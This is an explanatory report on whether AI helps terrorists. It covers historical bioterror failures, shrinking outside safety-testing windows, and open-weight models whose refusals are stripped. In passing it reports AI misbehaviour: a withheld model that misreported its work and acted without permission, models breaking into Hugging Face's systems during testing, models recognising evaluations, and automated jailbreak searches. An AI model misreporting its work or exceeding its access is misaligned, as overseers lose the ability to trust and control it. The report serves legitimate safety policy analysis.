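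All three groups lacked several things, and information was seldom the most important of them. A chatbot cannot supply a dangerous organism, a safe place to work or loyal staff. Aum's secrecy and rigid hierarchy also hindered it, according to Lawfare's summary of the study. Skill is also easy to lose. Broekaert and Clarke write that Islamic State's car bombs became less effective towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had been killed.

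The anthrax letters of 2001 do not fit this pattern. They killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory had sent them. Leitenberg considers the case extremely important because the sender had everything that Aum and al-Qaeda lacked. Sceptics can reply that an untrained gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, almost ten times as many as one of the country's leading experts had killed with anthrax. But the letters show how much a biological attack depends on expertise, which AI developers are trying to build into their models. CSIS notes that advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained people at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

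This history is good evidence that a list of instructions was never enough, but weaker evidence about an AI adviser that could repeatedly examine failed experiments and suggest what to change. Such an adviser might have told Aum early on that its material was harmless. The cult would still have faced the other obstacles, so the advice would have had to be right at one stage after another. Laboratory trials can measure some of this help, but a trial that provides safe materials and a working laboratory leaves out the obstacles that stopped al-Qaeda.

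Aum's failures are also less reassuring than they seem. Bleek attributes them as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be less inept. The cult also kept trying after repeated failures, and it switched to chemical weapons when its biological weapons did not work.

### Forecasts that failed

After the Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters, several prominent people predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. Leitenberg singles out the political scientist Graham Allison and Senator Richard Lugar, who published a survey of what supposedly informed people expected. No such attack had happened by 2018, and Leitenberg judged the threat from all four kinds of weapon to be very low.

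He also criticises how the US government assessed the danger. Its contractors simulated the spread of biological agents millions of times, varying the wind, temperature and other conditions. But they assumed the attackers had a high-quality agent, and did not ask who could have made or obtained one. Tests that grade only a chatbot's answers similarly do not measure whether a user could make or obtain such an agent.

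Predictions about cyberterrorism have not come true either. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes. Glazzard and colleagues point out that, as of May 2026, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists turned to knives and vehicles, and the technology that helped them most was livestreaming, which let them broadcast their attacks. The researchers see a long-standing pattern in which terrorists adopt new ways of communicating quickly but new ways of killing slowly.

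How much these failures count against today's warnings depends on what the forecasters predicted. If the chance of a mass-casualty CBRN attack had been 2 percent a year, the probability of 25 years without one would be about 60 percent. If the chance had been 50 percent per decade, that probability would be only about 18 percent. The record therefore discredits the higher forecasts much more than the lower ones, and a small annual risk of a very large attack could still justify considerable effort to prevent it.

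Terrorists' past record with cyberattacks is also a less reliable guide to the future than their record with biological weapons. This is because a model could do the work of the skilled hackers whom terrorist groups lacked, but it could not do a laboratory technician's work unless its user also had automated equipment.

### What the worry costs

Glazzard and colleagues also object to the attention that hypothetical catastrophes receive. Security agencies have limited money, staff and leadership time, and whatever they devote to AI-enabled terrorism is unavailable for other counterterrorism work. Glazzard and colleagues think some other malicious uses of AI, such as cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals, are more likely and potentially more damaging.

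Public alarm can also grow through what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. Glazzard and colleagues fear that such a cascade would push governments into useless or harmful measures. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which leaders justified partly by the fear that weapons of mass destruction would reach terrorists.

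This argument applies to some responses better than others. A government does harm if it takes officers away from monitoring known extremists to study imaginary AI plots. But AI companies pay for most pre-release testing, and requiring a developer to test its safeguards for longer takes few investigators away from other work. The drawback is a later release, which affects the company and its legitimate users.

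Tech Against Terrorism also makes an opportunity-cost argument. It complains that philanthropists who fund AI safety concentrate on remote scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, while the practical help AI gives violent people goes largely unexamined. Both the group and the sceptics want less money spent on speculation, but they disagree about whether terrorists' use of chatbots is speculative. Each new documented case makes the sceptics' position on this harder to defend.

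### Whether existing capacity leaves AI little to add

CSIS accepts much of the sceptical case. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and CSIS thinks groups keep using them because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and can expose the people involved. It expects AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent and does not expect a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks. But it thinks even small improvements matter where lone actors are already dangerous or a capable group already attacks often.

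Broekaert and Clarke are close to this view. They think AI makes the worst cases more severe but the likely ones only moderately worse, though small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects. They also write that when violent groups adopt a technology, their early attempts are usually clumsy, they then refine their methods, and effective use rises sharply only later. If AI follows the same course, the lack of impressive results so far may only mean that adoption is at an early stage.

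Extremists also differ in capability. A group that can overrun an army base probably has little to learn about shooting from a chatbot, but a teenager planning an attack alone may have a lot to learn. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) reports that between 2022 and 2025, authorities foiled 97 percent of terrorist plots that involved a minor and 68 percent of those that involved only adults. Vision of Humanity interprets this as a sign that young people's plots are often less sophisticated, but adds that their growing number makes up for it.

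By these rates, about three of every 100 plots involving a minor escape the authorities, compared with about 32 of every 100 adult plots. If better advice made minors' plots as hard to stop as adults', more than ten times as many would escape. That is a speculative upper bound, because many young plotters fail by talking too much online or confiding in an informant, which technical advice would not prevent. A teenager who asks a closed chatbot for help also creates another record for the police to find.

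For the simplest attacks, the sceptics' own evidence suggests that AI is more dangerous as a persuader than as an instructor. Millions of people can get a car or a knife, and almost none of them want to commit murder. Lack of ability cannot explain why such attacks are rare, so better instructions would change little. But if chatbots made even a few more people willing to attack, those people would already have the means. Glazzard and colleagues can fairly answer that nobody has shown chatbots doing this on any scale. Their case then depends on AI having little power to persuade, and the long record of attacks without AI is not evidence for that.

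## Whether faster releases leave too little time for safety testing

People who think AI companies release models too quickly claim that testers get less time with each model than they used to, and that more time would produce safeguards that work better against terrorists. There is good evidence for the first claim, at least for testers outside the companies. There is much less evidence for the second, and more time probably would not improve safeguards against models helping with the simplest attacks.

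### How long outside testers get

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and, 14 months later, GPT-4o. It released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 on June 26, at first only to customers the US government had cleared, as Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed ten weeks later. Anthropic has at times moved faster. It released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, and Fable 5 about two weeks later.

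Companies often do not say how long outside testers had access to a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published figures from companies' safety documents and testers' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The table below draws mainly on that list, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Among the testers, METR measures what models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests abilities relevant to biological weapons. AISI and CAISI are the British and American government institutes.

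| Model | Release | Time since an earlier model | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | OpenAI began recruiting experts about 7 months before |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 14 months (GPT-4) | Experts tested successive versions for about 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 4 months (GPT-4o) | METR: 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 5 months (o1-preview) | METR: 7 days |
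| o3 | April 2025 | 2 months (GPT-4.5) | METR: 15 days or 3 weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 4 months (o3) | METR: access 4 weeks before release, 3 weeks of work |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 months (GPT-5) | METR: 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 months (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | SecureBio: 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 10 weeks (GPT-5.6) | Apollo: 3 days |
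| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | METR: about 1 week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 7 months (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | AISI and Apollo: less than 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 8 weeks (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | AISI: 8 days; CAISI: 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 10 weeks (Claude Opus 4.5) | AISI: 3 working days; CAISI: 1 week |

Both companies released other models between some of these pairs, so many of the real intervals were shorter.

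Testing time may have fallen less steeply since 2023 than the figures suggest, because the entries for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover a whole programme of testing by many experts, while the later ones cover only the time given to a single organisation. The figures since September 2024 are easier to compare, and they range from three days to four weeks with no steady trend. Still, none of the 2026 figures exceeds eight days, whereas three models in 2025 got two weeks or more.

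In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4 but only days for its newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tests and checks on nearly finished models. In July 2026 some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

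Frequent releases do not force companies to keep outside testing short. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and AISI had three working days to test it. Four weeks of testing would have fitted easily between the two releases if Anthropic had finished a testable version earlier or delayed the launch. The length of outside testing depends more on how a company schedules the last month before a launch than on how often it releases models.

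### What companies do not disclose

The blogger's list covers 13 releases, of which eight are from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind said only that testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". Outside testers examined many other models for undisclosed lengths of time. The list includes no models from Meta, xAI or Chinese developers, so it leaves out nearly all the open-weight models that an extremist could download.

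Some testers get no early access. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Some models also come without a safety report. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. When asked, the company pointed to policies that concentrate safety testing on its most capable models. By contrast, Anthropic's report on Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, and the reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* admitted to skipping parts of it, having just read similar documents for three other Claude models.

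A company's own testing usually lasts longer than outside testing, but companies rarely publish its length either. By August 19, 2026, OpenAI had slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's staff had therefore been examining Astra for at least two weeks before the launch, compared with Apollo's three days. Many hours of testing can also fit into a short period. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, but 25 people could work 1,000 hours in one 40-hour week.

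### What more time adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what testers can do in shorter and longer periods. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and simple attacks, which catch obvious faults, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or rerun tests that failed. With at least 20 business days, the period an EU code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, they can do all of this and repeat tests often enough to get reliable statistics. More time also helps them catch false alarms, where a model looks more dangerous than it is.

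These conclusions come from company reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Charnock and colleagues did not measure how many more faults testers find in four weeks than in one. They also assume a fixed number of testers, so part of the benefit they describe comes from extra hours of expert work, which a company could also get by hiring more people. Longer testing also takes up the developer's staff time, may delay the release, and may cover a version that differs from the one the public gets.

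Two cases suggest that short testing windows limit what testers can learn. Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. According to the Financial Times account, testers found worrying abilities in GPT-4 only about two months into testing. If that is right, none of the windows since September 2024 would have been long enough to find them with the methods of 2022. But this is a recollection about one early model, tested when methods were still being invented, and today's testers start with far better tools.

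How much extra time helps also depends on what testers look for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week they find 30 percent of the faults still left in the areas they examine. They would find 30 percent of those faults in one week and 76 percent in four. But if half of the faults a terrorist could use were in areas that nobody examined, testers would find only 38 percent of the total in four weeks, and no more than 50 percent even in six months.

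The outside tests OpenAI describes for Astra focused on biology, cybersecurity, deception and unauthorised actions by the model. Doubling Apollo's three days of testing would have revealed more about deception but nothing about bomb plots. OpenAI does its own testing for extremism and violence. Some of its tests use long conversations in which no single message reveals that the user means harm, which is close to what worries Tech Against Terrorism. These long-conversation tests could benefit from more time, because testers have to simulate a slide towards violence that may take months.

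However, too little testing time is a poor explanation for a model's failure on plainly worded requests. A developer could run a single-question test like Tech Against Terrorism's first one in an afternoon. If a model fails it after release, the developer either did not ask those questions or did not act on the answers, and a longer testing period would not by itself change that. Fixing the fault may take longer than finding it, because the developer has to retrain the model without making it refuse innocent questions about subjects like chemistry or history.

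The case for long testing is stronger for biological weapons, because a dangerous answer may look harmless to anyone but a specialist and an attacker would need repeated help over many stages. A company can still act before it has all the evidence. Astra scored above the expert-based thresholds on three of four measures in OpenAI's biology tests, though two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, without waiting for further laboratory trials with human volunteers. This precaution reduces the need for a long study of what the model knows, but makes testing the safeguards more important.

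### Substitutes for time

Automated testing has made the thoroughness of safety tests less dependent on how many days they last. OpenAI uses AI models to search for prompts that get past its safeguards. One part of this work on Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That would take one chip almost 23 years, but 10,000 chips could do it in 20 hours. The searches found new ways to get forbidden help with hacking, and OpenAI added protections against them before launch. The company's 2025 reply about automated tests therefore has some merit, though an automated attacker finds only the kinds of failure that its designers built it to recognise.

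According to Axios, outside testers tend to share one capped connection to the model, so they use up their requests before the testing period ends. A higher cap might help them more than an extra week. Their access also depends on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side", and he attributes short testing windows to this.

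Better tests may matter more than longer testing. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that tests meant to be challenging for years become too easy within months. David Slater, whose company Armadin uses AI agents to attack computer systems, said that its agents had surpassed every public cybersecurity test within four weeks. He also said that the field was far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Testers learn nothing by spending longer on a test that every model passes. Writing a better test takes time, but they can do that between releases, without access to the next model.

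Another problem is that models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6 percent of samples at the highest setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because of this awareness and the short testing window. A longer window would not have stopped the model from recognising the tests.

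Developers can also keep testing a model while they release it gradually. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to approved customers about two weeks before its planned general launch on July 9, the date Holmberg gave in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also went first to a limited group of customers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Gradual release lets security firms look for flaws and prepare defences. It is less useful for discovering how extremists would misuse a model, because approved customers are the least likely to try.

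The developer of a closed model can still fix a fault after launch, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable 5. Any harm depends partly on how quickly someone notices the fault. Independent testers can help, but safeguards sometimes interfere with their tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 after its launch because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some also withheld their own test questions because Anthropic would have kept copies.

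The developer of an open-weight model has no such second chance, so the time before release matters much more. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years for the second time in a few weeks. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as quoted in Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*.

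### The release that OpenAI stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, within about two months of GPT-6 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to the same report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

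This is good evidence that pre-release testing can stop a launch even when a company is releasing models every few weeks. OpenAI held the model back even though its rivals were already releasing models faster, as Constellation Research had noted earlier that month. But neither fault involved terrorism. OpenAI was looking hard for this kind of behaviour because its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing that summer. It is unknown whether a similar decline in how often the model refused to help plan attacks would have stopped the release.

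Researchers who welcomed the decision also had reservations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone. He added that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem. This applies to terrorism risks too. If a developer spends an extra month teaching a model to refuse the exact questions on a test, the model may score better without otherwise changing much.

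### Whether faster releases have weaker safeguards

Nobody appears to have shown that models released faster have weaker safeguards. The closest thing to an example is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a safety report. The security firm SplxAI gave it and the older GPT-4o the same instructions for acting as a financial adviser, then ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to wander off topic and allow intentional misuse. Some of that difference came from the instructions, which SplxAI had written for GPT-4o, and the firm got better results after spending several hours rewriting them for GPT-4.1. The test also had little to do with violence, and the lack of a safety report is not evidence of how long OpenAI tested the model.

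OpenAI's own figures suggest the opposite. The company switched off its production filters and tested several models with prompts designed to get past their refusals. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model resisted.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 |
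| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 |
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-5.6 brought little improvement and Astra a great deal, although the intervals before their releases were about equally long. OpenAI credits new training methods for Astra's gains. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise the attacks.

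Releasing a closed model quickly can also bring better safeguards to the public sooner. If OpenAI had waited six months to release Astra, its users would have spent those months with an older model that was easier to misuse, unless the company had improved it. This advantage disappears when models with weaker safeguards remain available, as open-weight models do once people have downloaded them. A more capable successor may also give more dangerous help on the rare occasions when its safeguards fail.

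None of this proves that speed is harmless. The models in OpenAI's comparison differ in size, training and filters as well as in testing time, and the outside organisations given testing windows were looking for different things. A better experiment would hold the model fixed. A developer could randomly assign testers to two groups, give one group a week and the other four weeks, and count the faults relevant to terrorism that each group found. It could then make two copies of the model, fix one group's faults in the first and the other group's in the second, and see which copy better resisted a third group of attackers.

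## What changes when model weights can be downloaded

Anthropic could withdraw and repair Fable 5 in June 2026 because everyone used it through machines the company controlled. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot do this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

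Developers can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, and this may matter as much to the police as developers' inability to recall it. Someone who runs the model on a private computer has no account to close, and any record of the conversation is on that computer. Police could find the record after seizing the computer, but they would need some other reason to suspect its owner.

### Models without safeguards

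People have repeatedly removed the safeguards from open-weight models, sometimes within days of release. Researchers have done this even with a model as large as a trillion parameters.

In the pilot of its benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorism. Two of them were ordinary open-weight models whose safeguards outsiders had removed before uploading them to mainstream download sites. One of these complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with 100 percent, whereas the 27 models together refused more than half outright. Two models are a small sample, but a larger study by Sokhansanj, as summarised by the AI security company 10a Labs, found that such models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. These rates measure how often stripped models comply, but not whether their help is any good.

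For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the trained refusals. It found 3,471 originals uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged these models 8,164 times in compressed formats that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Until late 2025, about 89 new originals appeared each month. Removing refusals then became much easier, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

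At least 1,055 accounts had produced an uncensored model, 61 percent of them just one, but three accounts had published 52 percent of the repackaged copies. A hosting site could therefore reduce the supply more by acting against a few copiers than by pursuing every producer, though it could not eliminate the supply. One of the three accounts, which had published 936 repackaged models, disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models persist elsewhere.

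The company also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It considered the rest ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent, and 92 programs were for sexual role-play or stories. The count is good evidence that uncensored models are easy to get, but because terrorism was not among the categories, it is weak evidence that terrorists are getting them.

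The totals are also rough. An AI model sorted the search results in a single pass, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The company counted uploads, so the same model may be counted more than once, but it did not search private collections or Chinese hosting sites, which may hold many more models. About 41 percent of the uploads were small models of three to eight billion parameters, which can run on a laptop but are much less capable than the leading models.

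### How far open models trail closed ones

Removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable, so the help it can then give depends on how good open-weight models are. Researchers usually measure this by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its own index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task models can complete. AISI and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, measure only hacking ability.

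| Estimate | Ability compared | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days by December 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | 175 days when its weights came out, 177 days by December 3 |
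| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

By these measures, the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so the estimates differ partly because they were made on different dates. The estimates also compare only models the public can use, and the companies' unreleased models may be further ahead.

It is not clear that open models are catching up overall. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. In hacking, the gap was between 6 and 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, and AISI found that it had since narrowed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every model by one fixed set of tests, because tests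 become outdated. Once open and closed models can both pass an old test, for instance, it will show no gap even if one kind is much better at harder work.

None of these estimates measures how much a model would help someone kill people. The closest evidence is a biology test that OpenAI ran in 2025, before it published gpt-oss. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. This was only one test, and the models in it are now old.

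In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro has about the same general score as Fable 5.1. Anthropic treats Fable's restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, as able to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. If Kimi is as strong in biology as its general score suggests, anyone can already download a model with that ability. But a model can do well on general tests and much worse on questions about viruses, so only a biology test of Kimi could settle this.

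AISI thinks of the gap as preparation time. Companies with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers can use similar models without safeguards. A software company can do a lot in four months, but biological defences, such as better disease surveillance or new vaccines, usually take much longer to build.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

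Beijing-based Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. For the 11 days in between, K3 was in effect a closed model that Moonshot could still have fixed or withdrawn. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment on July 23, even though the US government's voluntary review of new models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones.

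UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested only K3's hacking ability. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US closed models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two most reliable closed models.

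In another test, the institutes gave the models 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser and asked them to turn each into a working attack. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target, while the best closed models achieved it 20 times on average.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so a hacker would not have needed to remove them. The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have helped a hacker less than these scores suggest. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way through. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly protected organisations on its own if someone first gave it access to their network.

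Moonshot published the weights four days later, as planned. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that they came with a restrictive licence. A licence can influence what companies do with a model, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a murder. The assessment was preliminary and did not cover biology, explosives or attack planning, which matter more for most kinds of terrorism.

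Moonshot took more precautions with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about hacking from the model's training but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company said it did not want to publish the weights of a model that was better at hacking than the best existing ones. It released the model in October and the weights on November 4.

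Kimi K3.1 Pro was still very capable at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5, from June, was then the best closed model, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap in hacking ability had broadly held since July. Kimi refused none of the tasks, although nobody had modified it, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026).

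Moonshot met its stated aim, because closed models had already reached this level. But about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users, anyone could download a model that was about as good at hacking. Such a model could make up for terrorists' lack of skilled hackers, though most terrorists have so far preferred guns and bombs to cyberattacks.

### What limits a stripped model

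Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia A100, a chip used in many data centres, holds at most 80 gigabytes, so a user would need 18 of them just to load the model. Each chip costs thousands of dollars, which puts 18 out of reach for most lone actors, though not for a well-funded group.

Renting the chips is much cheaper than buying them, but it leaves a customer record. Someone could also run a stripped copy in a country with lax rules and sell access to it. Customers would need no hardware, but they would have to trust a stranger who could keep logs or pass them to the police. They would lose much of the privacy that makes a stripped model attractive to terrorists.

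Small models avoid these problems but know less. Removing a model's refusals can also damage its other abilities, and this damage is hard to predict for the largest models.

The developers of Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, tested before release whether stripped versions would help an attacker. They examined both the stripped and normal versions in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*). In the cases they tried, neither version gave useful dual-use information, by which they mean military and similar knowledge that could help someone prepare an attack on civilians.

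The stripped versions produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons meant to kill indiscriminately, but none contained enough information to make the weapon at home or went beyond what was already on the web. These recipes are a clear case of what Glazzard and colleagues call a false affordance.

These results are reassuring about Apertus, and they show that removing a model's refusals does not automatically make it useful to an attacker. But they are limited evidence about the strongest open models, which have far more knowledge. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. The team also did not test for help with biological weapons, because making them takes specialised equipment, or with nuclear weapons, because the parts are so hard to obtain. They considered such tests important for leading models but not a priority for one of this size.

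Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model can output less of it if someone removes its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that this protects open-weight models more robustly than other methods. But training collections are so large that some dangerous material is likely to get through, and removing too much makes the model less useful. Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models, but researchers have been able to restore it with little effort. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues still considered protections for open-weight models "immature".

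Evidence from Kimi K3.1 Pro hints that filtering works poorly against hacking, which relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot would have to compare the model with an unfiltered copy to show how much the filtering achieved. Filtering out dangerous biology takes away less of a model's usefulness, because a coding assistant doesn't need information on how to grow a virus.

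### What people gain from open models

Open-weight models let people do things that closed ones make difficult or impossible. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without an internet connection, because the model is small enough to fit on the phone.

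AISI adds that no company can change or withdraw a model that an organisation runs itself, and that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights. Open models can also be cheap to use, which helps attackers as well as schools and hospitals. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the Anthropic models it tested.

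People who defend open release also argue that it makes everyone safer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Zhang similarly argues that a defender has to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one.

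This exchange is mainly about hacking, where attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. The defensive argument is weaker for physical attacks, because a model that helps someone plan a shooting does not give the people in the building a comparable way to protect themselves. The other benefits apply to both kinds of attack, but many come from small models, which a developer could keep publishing while withholding its largest one.

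### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

The 2025 forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* tries to weigh these benefits against the risk of biological weapons. It estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make such weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, about 18 times the number terrorists killed in 2025. The average includes a small chance of a catastrophe, and in most years nobody would die.

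The estimate starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, which the author says killed around 30 million people. In the author's view, open models with this ability would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching the estimate of 100,000 with pandemics of that size would require an increase of about 0.33 points. The author does not show the full calculation but mentions two possibilities that could account for the difference: worse pandemics, and one attack inspiring others, as happens with mass shootings.

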